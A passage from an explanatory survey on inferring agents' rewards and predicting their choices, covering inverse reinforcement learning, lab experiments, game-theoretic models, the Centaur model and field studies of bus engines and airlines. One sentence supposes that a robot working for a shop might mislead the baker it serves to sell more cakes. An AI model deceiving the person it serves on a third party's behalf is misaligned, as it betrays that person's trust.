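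A second experiment simulated three slightly spiteful chefs who worked in pairs. The researchers inferred each chef's own reward, then built an artificial partner that followed one chef's inferred reward and whose altruism they could set. With data from all three pairs, this partner behaved almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards. An existing method that used data from one pair was less reliable. Raising the intended altruism of a partner built with that method did not help the other chef and sometimes left them worse off, because the method had not separated the chefs' own rewards from their spite towards each other.

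The model assumes that agents know one another's own rewards, because otherwise their behaviour would change as they learned about each other. It therefore does not apply to agents whose rewards are private. It also assumes that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. If Dana tidies more for Eli only because she likes him better than Farah, the calculation above gives the wrong answer.

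An observer can also learn from agents whose choices are still changing. If Dana and Eli tried both apps at first, a record of those early weeks might show whether she followed him to B. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses such records to infer a hidden payoff rule, such as a system of road tolls. For each candidate rule, the method calculates what every agent would have earned in each round from each possible action. It uses these payoffs to update a running score for each action, and the logit rule turns the scores into probabilities for the next round. The method then picks the payoff rule that makes the whole record most likely.

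In this model, an agent's behaviour depends only on the differences between its payoffs, given what the others did, so the method can recover only these differences. It recovered them reliably in simulations, some with as many as a hundred agents. But it assumes a model of how the agents learn instead of assuming equilibrium, and if that model is wrong, it could infer the wrong payoffs.

### When the observed agent responds to the observer

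In all these methods, the observer does not take part in the game. But when a household robot is trying to learn what its owner wants, the owner can see the robot and may act in a way that helps it learn. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan described *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a human and a robot have a common reward that only the human knows.

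Suppose a baker values each loaf at v and each cake at 1 − v, where v is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.45, 0.55 or 0.8. First she makes two loaves, two cakes, or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes ten loaves, ten cakes, or six of each.

When v is 0.45, a baker who ignores the robot makes two cakes, because they are worth 1.1 to her and one of each is worth 1. The robot can then tell only that v is 0.2 or 0.45. Ten cakes are worth 6.75 on average and the mixture is worth 6, so the robot makes ten cakes. These are worth 5.5 to her, for a total of 6.6.

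She can do better by making one of each, if the robot understands this to mean that v is near the middle. The robot then makes six of each, and her total is 7. She gives up 0.1 on her own baking to gain 0.5 from the robot's. If v were 0.2, she would still make two cakes, so the robot could also be more certain what two cakes mean.

A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would find the mixed batch hard to explain, since a mixed batch isn't her best choice under any of the four values when she bakes alone. The robot should therefore take into account that she is choosing for its benefit as well as her own. But the batch is informative only if she and the robot interpret it the same way, as with a hint in Hanabi.

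The baker and the robot share a reward, so she has no reason to mislead it. She might have a reason if the robot worked for a shop that wanted to sell her more cakes. Someone else's robot might also interfere with her feedback.

### Paying the agents

An observer whose reward differs from the agents' can still learn from them by changing their incentives. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues study a *principal* who watches agents play an unknown game, sends them signals and pays them for particular actions. Each agent only has to be a *no-regret* learner, meaning that in the long run it could not have earned noticeably more per round by sticking to any single action. The agents do not need to be in equilibrium. Many standard learning algorithms are no-regret, including some that use only the agent's own past payoffs.

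Suppose that when Eli uses app A, Dana gets 0.7 from using A and 0.4 from using B. An extra payment of 0.3 for using B would make her indifferent, so the principal could find the gap by raising the payment until she switches. But this isn't reliable if Dana is a learner, because her behaviour also depends on past payments. After a month of generous payments for B, she might keep using it for some time after it stopped being worthwhile.

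Zhang and colleagues solve this by treating the payments as moves in a zero-sum game. Dana tries to maximize her total reward, and the principal adjusts the payments to minimize it. When she uses one app more, the principal lowers the payment for that app relative to the other. In the game's only equilibrium, the payment for B is 0.3 higher than the payment for A, which exactly cancels her preference. As both sides keep adjusting, the average payments approach this equilibrium, even if her choices keep fluctuating. The principal can then infer her preference from the average payments.

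When there are several agents, the principal uses signals to learn each agent's payoffs separately. Zhang and colleagues prove that the principal can learn all the payoffs to within ε in a number of rounds that is a polynomial in the number of joint outcomes, divided by ε². This is practical only for small games, since the number of joint outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The principal still cannot learn everything. If Eli using A makes Dana happier by the same amount whichever app she uses herself, this doesn't affect her choices, so the payments won't reveal it. The principal learns enough to predict her choices, but may not learn which outcome she would like most.

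The principal can learn more by paying agents than by only watching them. Eli would never have moved to B by himself, but the principal can pay him to. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, so any payment above 1 outweighs whatever he would lose by switching. If Dana then follows him, the coordination game is the best of the three explanations. If she stays with A, she probably prefers A anyway, and the principal can find out how strongly by seeing how much it must pay her to use B. Payments also express the differences in each agent's rewards in a common unit, money, but they don't show whether a euro matters as much to Dana as it does to Eli.

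The guarantee depends on how the agents respond to payments. If Dana worked out what the principal was doing, she might refuse to use B for a while in the hope of a larger payment. She would be turning down money she could have earned, so she would not be a no-regret learner and the theorem would not apply to her.

Many observers also cannot pay the agents they observe. A driver at a merge, for example, can only change her own driving, perhaps by edging forward to see whether the other car makes room. Zhang and colleagues cite strong impossibility results showing that a principal who can change only its own actions cannot, in general, learn an agent's payoffs without knowing how the agent learns.

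## Laboratory experiments on predicting people

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, decide who sees them and record every choice. They have used this control to study how people infer one another's aims and to test how well different models predict people's choices.

### Aliens in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals roughly as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot moving across a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal and could not pass through walls. The grid had three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

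In the model, the alien receives a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, and chooses its moves by the logit rule. The observer infers the goal from these moves using Bayes' rule.

Suppose the alien needs 10 steps to reach A if it goes round the wall and 11 if it goes through the gap. To reach B, it needs 12 steps going round and 9 going through. If it picks a route by the logit rule with a sensitivity of 1, it goes round 73 per cent of the time when it wants A and 5 per cent of the time when it wants B. An observer who thought the two goals equally likely, and then saw it go round, should give A a probability of 94 per cent. If the wall had no gap, the alien would have to go round to reach either goal, and the observer would learn nothing about which one it wanted from seeing it do so.

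The viewers reasoned this way too. When the wall was solid, they rated A and B about equally likely until the alien had passed the wall. When the alien ignored a gap and went around the wall, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps fitted both goals equally well.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four paths by the same alien and rated which of two routes it was more likely to take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

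| What the observer assumes about the alien | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way to a fixed goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row shows a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move. In the first two experiments it did almost as well as the best model, falling short mainly in a few displays designed to expose its weakness. It did much worse in the third, where viewers had to predict the alien's behaviour in a new situation. If an alien kept detouring to the same spot from different starting points, viewers concluded that it meant to go there and expected it to do so again.

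No single model was best in all three experiments. A researcher predicting inferences in a fourth task would therefore have to guess which kinds of goal people would consider. The correlations also measure agreement with the average viewer, not accuracy about the alien.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to goals that concern another agent. Its model infers whether one agent is helping or hindering another, such as one trying to climb a hill, by assuming that each plans with the other in mind.

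### The student and the food trucks

The alien could see the whole maze, so viewers did not have to work out what it believed. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a way to infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tests a model of this kind in more detail.

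In one experiment, sixteen viewers saw displays in which a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to the campus, but it has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. In one scene, he walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food. The viewers rated how much he wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find in the far spot. They concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck there, although it did not appear in the scene.

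In the model, the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans a route that weighs the food against the walking. The observer considers many combinations of desires and initial beliefs and gives more probability to those that make the student's path likely. The researchers compared this model with two versions that each lacked one part, and with a formula based only on the direction of movement.

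Another experiment reversed the task. Viewers knew which of three food carts the student liked best but not where the carts were, and had to infer their positions from his path. Drivers make a similar inference when the car ahead brakes for something they can't see and they brake too.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
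| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

An observer who ignores the effort of walking is bad even at inferring beliefs. If detours were not unpleasant, the student's long detour would not show that he expected something good behind the building. The movement formula matched the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted ten separate weights to people's ratings, and it needed 48 for the task with the carts. In the full model, they fitted only the sensitivity β.

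Baker and colleagues left out five of their 78 scenarios from the first experiment because no rational student would have taken those paths. The results therefore show what people infer from behaviour that makes sense given some belief and some desire, but not what they infer when someone hesitates or gets lost.

### Costs, rewards and children

A choice reveals only the balance between a reward and the cost of getting it. Suppose a puppet can take a biscuit from a low shelf or a cake from a high one, and it takes the biscuit. If r is the reward and c the effort, an observer learns only that

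r(biscuit) − c(low shelf) > r(cake) − c(high shelf)

A puppet that takes biscuits within easy reach instead of climbing for cake may prefer biscuits or be bad at climbing. An observer who knows that it prefers cake can infer that it finds climbing hard, and one who knows that it climbs easily can infer that it prefers biscuits. Julian Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz found in 2015 that five- and six-year-olds can make both inferences. They call this reasoning a naive utility calculus.

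Some of the ability to predict others seems to begin in infancy. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants six to twelve months old expected a moving shape to keep taking an efficient route to its goal when its surroundings changed.

Distinguishing cost from reward matters for prediction because they can change separately. A lorry that leaves a long gap on a hill may have a cautious driver or a heavy load. The lorry might be empty on the return journey, but a cautious driver would still be cautious.

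People also draw such conclusions without seeing any behaviour. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger give the example of an open door, which may suggest that someone left in a hurry. Their model reconstructs what the person probably did, then infers the mental state behind it.

### Copying people with similar tastes

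People can use what they infer about someone else's reward to decide what to do themselves. A traveller who can't read the menu might order the same dish as a friend with similar tastes. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) tested this with 150 British adults, who moved around a grid collecting coloured gems. They earned points according to each gem's colour and lost a point for each step. Before their own turn, participants watched two simulated agents collect gems, only one of which had the same reward function as they did.

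The researchers then hid information, so that copying became useful, and recorded which agent's path each participant followed more closely.

| What the participant did not know | Number who followed the agent with the same reward |
|---|---|
| Where the gems were | 63 of 72 in both rounds |
| What the new gems were worth | 50 of 72, then 55 of 72 |
| What the new gems were worth, with only new agents to copy | 52 of 78, then 41 of 78 |

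In the last row, participants had seen only that one of the new agents chose the same gems as the earlier agent who shared their reward. They had never been able to compare the new agents' choices with their own tastes. Two-thirds followed that new agent in the first round, but in the second and final round the split was no different from chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some people used the final round to find out what the other gem was worth.

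The evidence for this indirect inference is weaker than for the direct kind. Only 16 of those 78 people mentioned it when explaining their choices, and 53 people in the whole experiment mentioned choosing at random. Participants may also have copied the agent that seemed more competent, although they were told that all the agents were equally capable.

### Several predictions for one game

The studies described so far compare models with people's judgements about simulated characters. Behavioural economists more often test models against what people choose when each person's payoff depends on the others' choices. Suppose Iris and Jon play the following game once, choosing at the same time. Iris's payoff is listed first.

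| | Jon plays C | Jon plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Iris plays A** | 9, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Iris plays B** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Jon always does better with D. If Iris foresees this, she plays B. The only Nash equilibrium is (B, D). But A is tempting because it offers Iris a possible payoff of 9, and it is her better choice if Jon is more than 25 per cent likely to play C.

**Level-k models** assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player picks at random. At level 1, Iris expects Jon to pick at random, so she plays A, which is worth 5.5 to her on average, against 3.5 for B. At level 2, she expects Jon to reason at level 1 and play D, so she plays B.

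In **cognitive hierarchy models**, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced in 2004, each player allows for all the levels below their own. Suppose 20 per cent of people are at level 0, 30 per cent at level 1 and 50 per cent at level 2. A level-2 Iris thinks that Jon is at level 0 with probability 0.4 and at level 1 with probability 0.6. She therefore expects him to play C with probability 0.2, so she plays B. Across the population, 60 per cent of people in Iris's position play B, made up of everyone at level 2 and the half of level-0 players who do so by chance.

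The stag hunters played a **quantal response equilibrium**, a noisy kind of equilibrium that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Under the logit rule with a sensitivity of 1, Jon plays D 73 per cent of the time, since D is always worth 1 more to him than C. He plays C the other 27 per cent, which is just enough to make A the better choice for Iris. She also makes mistakes, and plays B 46 per cent of the time.

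| Model | Chance of D that Iris expects | Chance that Iris plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Level 1 | 50 per cent | 0 |
| Level 2 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Depends on her level | 60 per cent |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 73 per cent | 46 per cent |

All these models use the same payoffs, so knowing both players' rewards does not settle what Iris will do. The choice of model also affects what an observer infers about Iris's payoffs from her actions. Suppose an observer who does not know her payoffs sees her play A and assumes a Nash equilibrium. The observer would conclude that Iris foresaw D, and therefore that she likes A at least as much as B when Jon plays D. In fact, she gets half as much from A as from B in that case. A level-1 Iris plays A because she has failed to predict Jon, and the observer would mistake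 this failure for a preference.

### A test on 2,416 games

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) compared such models on a much larger set of games than earlier studies. They generated 1,208 payoff tables with two choices for each player and had people play each table from both sides, which gives 2,416 games. The 4,673 participants, all in the United States, each played 20 different games, with a new partner every time, for a total of 93,460 choices. They were not told any results until the end.

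The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action from the eight payoffs, without any theory of how people reason. They used its accuracy on games it had not seen as the upper benchmark. A model's *completeness* is its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the network's improvement. The typical errors in the table below show roughly how far a model's predictions were from the actual shares. They are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) reported in the paper's preprint.

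| Model | Typical error, in percentage points | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 22 per cent |
| Both actions equally likely | 30 | 0 |
| Level 1 with noise | 16 | 77.5 per cent |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 15 | 82 per cent |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and beliefs about others' noise | 13 | 86 per cent |
| Quantal response equilibrium with the same additions | 14 | 86 per cent |
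| Level 2 as above, with noise that varies by game | 10 | 96 per cent |
| Neural network | 9 | 100 per cent |

Nash equilibrium did worse by this measure of error than assuming people choose at random. It often predicts that everyone will take the same action, which is a large error if a third of them take the other action. It contains some information about which games favour which action, and its completeness score is based only on that.

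Most of the improvement came from allowing for noise. A level-1 player ignores the partner's payoffs, yet a model of only noisy level-1 players had a completeness of 77.5 per cent. Level-2 reasoning and quantal response equilibrium performed almost equally well once they had the same additions. The data therefore give strong evidence that people respond noisily to incentives, but much weaker evidence about how they form expectations of a partner.

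About 39 people made the choice in each game. With so few people, even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would typically miss the observed share by 6 or 7 percentage points, so the network had little room to improve. But the network predicts only what a group will do. Even if it correctly predicts that 60 per cent of people will choose A, a partner who expects each person to choose A will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

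The largest remaining gain came from letting the amount of noise differ between games. People chose more consistently when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were noisier when finding an equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, or when each action was better in some cases and worse in others. Zhu and colleagues combined these and other features into an index of complexity. In a second experiment, with 1,008 new people and 500 new games, participants took longer over games with higher complexity scores and were less sure of their choices. The correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24), and in the preprint the features explained only about a third of the variation in estimated noise.

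### Small stakes and printed payoffs

Participants in the main experiment earned 2 dollars, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents based on one randomly selected game out of 20. Each point was worth a cent. Choosing an action worth 10 more points in a game therefore raised a person's expected earnings by only half a cent, so some of the noise may be because people reasonably didn't think hard about so little money. Higher stakes might reduce the noise, but this experiment did not vary them.

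People may also have cared about more than money. The experimenter knows how much each outcome pays but not how much the participant values it. The gap between the two players' highest possible payoffs was one of the strongest predictors of noise. If a person gave up a few points because an outcome seemed unfair, a model based only on points would treat that choice as noise.

A printed payoff table isolates the forward problem, because researchers can test the choice rule without also inferring the payoffs. But it removes the difficulty that agents with private rewards face. Iris can read Jon's payoffs off the page, whereas a driver has to guess what another driver wants. Zhu and colleagues point out that outcomes, intentions and strategies can all be ambiguous in real life.

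The tasks were also brief and gave no feedback, so the results describe how people play a game the first time they see it. This is useful for predicting a stranger in an unfamiliar situation, but commuters have merged thousands of times and have had the chance to learn a local convention. Zhu and colleagues also excluded games whose only equilibrium requires randomising, such as matching pennies, where theory gives the strongest reasons to expect prediction to fail.

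### Centaur

All the models of strategic play above except the neural network start from payoffs and a rule for responding to them, but Centaur uses neither. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by training a language model further on written records of psychological experiments. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, and added new parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of that number. The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each record describes the task in words and lists what a participant saw and did. They trained the model to predict only the participant's responses.

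The main test used the 10 per cent of participants in each experiment whom the researchers had held back from training. Centaur predicted their choices better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models and 56 per cent for Llama.

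Binz and colleagues also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data, where the same measure gives the following probabilities.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60 per cent | 53 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Choosing among three slot machines instead of two | 66 per cent | 54 per cent | 38 per cent |
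| Logical reasoning | 19 per cent | 15 per cent | No comparison |

These results suggest that records from many related tasks can help to predict behaviour in a new one, even without an inferred reward.

Another test was closer to predicting a partner. It used an earlier study in which people had tried to predict a player's moves in four economic games. Some of the players were human, and others were artificial agents with matched statistics. Given the same task, Centaur predicted the human players correctly 64 per cent of the time and the artificial ones 35 per cent. The original participants had also found the artificial players harder to predict. Binz and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that Centaur resembles people, but the gap in accuracy also means that a good model of people can be a poor model of other agents.

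*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the possibility that Centaur's accuracy does not depend on understanding the tasks. In the main test, Centaur receives a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. Someone who has pressed the same key nine times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can learn this without using the instructions. Such a shortcut would stop working well if the person's reasons for pressing the key changed.

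Other critics tested how Centaur behaves by itself. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall far more digits in short-term memory than a person can, and gave reaction times that no human could achieve. A model can predict a person's responses well when it sees their earlier ones, but still behave unlike a person when it has only its own outputs to continue from. Binz and colleagues had run some simulations in which Centaur continued from its own outputs, and it passed them. In a task with two slot machines, for example, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people.

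Live Science reported on a later study, which suggested that Centaur was mainly very good at memorising patterns. Centaur's developers did not respond to the outlet's questions before publication.

Another objection is that prediction does not explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Psych-101 is a valuable resource but disputes that Centaur contributes much to a theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues had described turning the model into a theory as the next step, and their paper includes an example of how this might work. People had chosen between two products using expert ratings. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple written rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. After the researchers changed the rule to allow for this, it fitted the data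 as well as Centaur did.

This objection matters less to an agent that only needs to predict its partner's next action. A bigger limitation for such an agent is that Psych-101 consists mostly of experiments on learning and individual decisions. Binz and colleagues plan to add more social psychology and economic games, which would show whether the same approach can predict people who are also trying to predict each other.

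## Field data from firms, drivers, animals and deployed AI systems

Field data only record what somebody did, so the researcher has to guess both the formula for the payoffs and the numbers in it. These data are easiest to use when one person makes the decisions and nobody else reacts to them, as in a well-known study of a bus garage.

### Harold Zurcher's engines

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he could leave a bus's engine alone or replace it with a rebuilt one. An old engine costs more to run and is more likely to break down, but replacing engines too early wastes money. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) tried to infer the costs Zurcher was weighing, including one nobody had written down, the goodwill he thought the company lost when a bus broke down.

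Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. He had replaced engines 124 times, after about 216,000 miles on average, with a range of 83,000 to 387,000. Rust estimated his model on 104 of the newer buses, for which he also had the cost of replacement parts and labour.

Zurcher replaced the engines of the newest buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of buses bought in 1975, even though a replacement cost more for the newest buses ($9,499 versus $7,513). If he was keeping costs down, we can infer without a model that the newest buses' running costs rose faster with mileage.

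The model makes this reasoning exact. Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles, and j the number of steps the bus adds in a month. Zurcher's two options are worth

keep: −θx/1000 + δ × E[V(x + j)]

replace: −R + δ × E[V(j)]

where θ is how fast running costs rise, R is the cost of a replacement, δ is the monthly discount factor and V is the value of making the best decisions from then on. As in other dynamic discrete choice models, random shocks stand for whatever Zurcher knew and the records omit, such as whether a mechanic was free. Rust's estimates are the values of θ and R that make Zurcher's actual decisions most probable.

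Ferrall (2023) repeated the estimation in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* and reported the original results alongside his own. The table gives the original estimates for all 104 buses. The last column converts them to dollars by setting R equal to the average replacement cost of $8,062.

| Assumption about Zurcher | R | θ | Extra running cost per month at 200,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| He looked ahead (δ = 0.9999) | 9.76 | 2.63 | $87 |
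| He ignored the future (δ = 0) | 7.31 | 70.28 | $3,102 |

A manager who looks ahead may spend $8,062 to save $87 a month, because the saving lasts for years and grows as the old engine would have aged. A manager who ignores the future would spend the money only if that month's saving justified it, so the second model has to assign old engines a very high running cost. The same decisions therefore imply running costs that differ by a factor of 36, depending on the discount factor. This real maintenance log shows the kind of sensitivity described by Skalse and Abate's theorems.

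The data favour the first explanation. If Zurcher had ignored the future, a difference in fit this large would have had a probability of about 0.0004. The evidence is weaker when the newest buses and the 1975 buses are taken separately, with probabilities of about 0.03 and 0.05. It also depends on assuming that running costs rise linearly with mileage. If the cost at each mileage could be any number, a manager who ignored the future could produce any pattern of replacements, and the test would be impossible.

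Ferrall also found that the original computer program rounded mileages up where it should have rounded them down, which gave the wrong mileage in the months when Zurcher replaced an engine. Correcting this hardly changed the test's result.

Rust wanted to know how the demand for engines depends on their price. He could not learn this directly from the cost data, which gave only one average price for each group of buses. With the costs he had recovered, he could solve the model again for any other price and add up the predicted replacements.

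The prediction for a new engine price depends on which explanation is right, even though both could fit the manager's record at the old price. Suppose there are no shocks and no discounting, a new engine costs R, and an engine's monthly running cost rises by k every month. Replacing engines every T months costs an average of R/T + kT/2 a month, which is lowest when T is the square root of 2R/k. If the price of an engine doubles, a manager who plans ahead therefore keeps each engine 41 per cent longer. A manager who ignores the future waits until one month's extra running cost equals R, so he keeps each engine twice as long.

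Rust thought an optimising model suited Zurcher because he had over 20 years' experience and a job to keep. But the company also moved its older buses to quieter routes, which is another way to put off a replacement. Rust left this out to keep the model simple. If engines became much more expensive, the company might move more buses this way, and the model would overestimate how many engines the company would buy.

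### Airlines that watch each other

Unlike Zurcher's engines, a firm's rivals might change their behaviour in response to what it does. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Haojie Liu and Zihan Lin work out what an observer would have to see to recover the payoffs of a firm with rivals. They assume that the observer knows the firm's discount factor and the distribution of its random shocks. Even then, two things can prevent the observer from recovering the payoffs.

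Suppose an airline decides every quarter whether to fly a route, and the market on that route is either quiet or busy. The first difficulty is reward shaping. Suppose the airline also gets a bonus of 10 whenever the market is busy, and each action carries a charge equal to the expected bonus from that action next quarter, after discounting. If the market becomes busy half the time when the airline flies and a fifth of the time when it stays away, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a charge of 4.5 for flying and 1.8 for staying away. The bonus and the charges cancel out, so the airline behaves as if neither existed.

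The bonus and the charge cancel only under one *transition law*, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions. Suppose a new runway lets the market grow faster, so that flying leads to a busy market 80 per cent of the time. Flying now brings an expected bonus of 7.2 for the same charge of 4.5, and the airline flies more often than it would without the bonus. An observer who has seen behaviour under both laws can tell the two sets of payoffs apart. Seeing the rival behave differently under the old law would not help, because the charges can already vary with the rival's actions.

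The second difficulty is that the airline decides before it knows what its rival will do, so its choices depend only on averages over the rival's actions. Suppose that, whether or not the airline flies the route itself, it gains 1 in a quiet market if the rival stays away and loses 4 if the rival flies. In a busy market, it gains 4 if the rival stays away and loses 6 if the rival flies. The table shows the airline's average gain or loss under four policies the rival might follow.

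| Rival's policy | Chance that it flies in a quiet market | Chance that it flies in a busy market | Airline's average in a quiet market | Airline's average in a busy market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 60 per cent | 60 per cent | −2 | −2 |
| Halfway between them | 40 per cent | 50 per cent | −1 | −1 |
| Reversed | 50 per cent | 30 per cent | −1.5 | 1 |

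Under each of the first three policies, the airline's average payoff is the same in both kinds of market. Flying or staying away doesn't change it, and the airline has no reason to prefer a quiet market or a busy one. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show that the rival matters to it, although the rival's presence lowers its payoff by 5 in one market and 10 in the other. Under the reversed policy, the airline does better in a busy market, and its efforts to keep the market busy would reveal the hidden payoffs. So two policies are not enough, and a third helps only if it is not a mixture of the first two.

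This explains Liu and Lin's numbers for the smallest case, which has two states and two actions each for the firm and its rival. The firm has eight unknown payoffs. Each combination of a transition law and a rival policy gives two equations, one for each state, comparing the values of the firm's two actions. Three policies under one law give six equations, which leave two directions in which the payoffs can vary and still satisfy the equations. A second law brings the total to twelve equations, of which seven are independent. These determine the payoffs up to a constant added to all eight, which never affects a choice.

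With M states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, the observer needs at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) rival policies, rounded up. Five rivals that can each enter or stay out have 32 combinations of actions, which requires at least 33 policies. As with a single agent, assuming a formula for the payoff replaces much of the variation the data would otherwise need. If each of the five rivals' presence changes the firm's payoff by a separate amount that doesn't depend on the other rivals, seven policies and two transition laws are enough when there are at least six states. One law can also be enough, but the observer then needs at least twelve policies if the firm has two actions.

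### Identified is not the same as measured

An observer who has seen enough different laws and policies can, in principle, work out the payoffs from perfect knowledge of everyone's behaviour. Real observers have only samples, and Liu and Lin point out that identifying payoffs is not the same as measuring them. Suppose the rival flies 50.0 per cent of the time in one set of markets, 50.1 per cent in another and 50.2 per cent in a third. These can count as three different policies, so the payoffs may be identified. But if the rival's presence lowers the airline's payoff by 5, going from one policy to the next changes the airline's average payoff by 0.005, and random variation in a few hundred decisions would hide a change that small.

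They prove a limit on how much such data can reveal. Let η be the furthest that any rival's policy moves from a common baseline, and let d be the largest number of rivals whose actions affect the firm's payoff jointly. The strength of the weakest signal in the data is then at most a constant times η to the power d, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to

1 / η^(2d)

If a single rival's policy varies a tenth as much, measuring the harm it does takes about a hundred times as much data. Two rivals together may do more harm than the sum of what each does alone. If both their policies vary a tenth as much, measuring that extra harm takes about ten thousand times as much data. The rivals decide independently, so if each changes its probability of entering by 0.1, the part of the average that depends on both changes by only about 0.01. Observing more transition laws doesn't remove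 this limit, because it doesn't make the rivals' policies more varied.

The usual way of calculating uncertainty can hide the problem, because it treats the estimated policies and transition laws as exact. In Liu and Lin's simulations with two rivals and 8,000 markets, conventional 95 per cent intervals for payoffs that depended on a rival contained the true value only about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Their method accounts for the error in these estimates and gives wider intervals, some unbounded.

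They then applied this method to American Airlines, with Southwest as the rival, using US flight records from 2016 to 2019. An airline counted as active on a route if it made at least twelve departures in a quarter. Both airlines appeared on 241 routes, and Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 route-quarters, so the records contain very little evidence of what American does when Southwest is absent.

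Liu and Lin split the routes into six groups by period and distance to get six estimates of Southwest's policy. They described each market by its level of demand and whether each airline had been active in the previous quarter. This gave 12 states and 48 unknown payoffs. The equations had a rank of 42, so 42 of the 48 dimensions of the payoffs affect the predicted behaviour. Full identification needs a rank of 47, since the constant can never be recovered. Liu and Lin could therefore identify only some of Southwest's effects on American's payoffs.

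Even the identified effects were measured very imprecisely. Liu and Lin express payoffs in logit units, where the difference between two actions' values is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. American's observed behaviour covered a range of 8.9 units, roughly the distance between a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of flying. The interval for the best-placed effect of Southwest was 52.7 units wide. Narrowing it to 8.9 would take about 35 times as much information, although Liu and Lin give this figure only as a benchmark.

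A simpler model, in which Southwest's actions have no effect on American's payoffs, also passed the test. In that model, the interval for the best-measured payoff difference was only 0.29 units wide, because assuming that Southwest has no effect removes the difficult part of the problem. The data could not have shown whether this assumption is true, so the result doesn't establish that American is indifferent to Southwest.

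The differences between the six groups may not reflect real differences in policy. A typical combination of group and state had only eight observations. Liu and Lin divided the data in five ways, and in three of them Southwest's behaviour varied no more than chance would produce. The groups also contained different kinds of route, with different fuel prices, so American's payoffs may have differed between groups.

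Past frequencies are still enough to predict American's behaviour while Southwest stays. Predicting what American would do if Southwest left is harder, and even an excellent method cannot give a precise answer from these data.

### Drivers who give way

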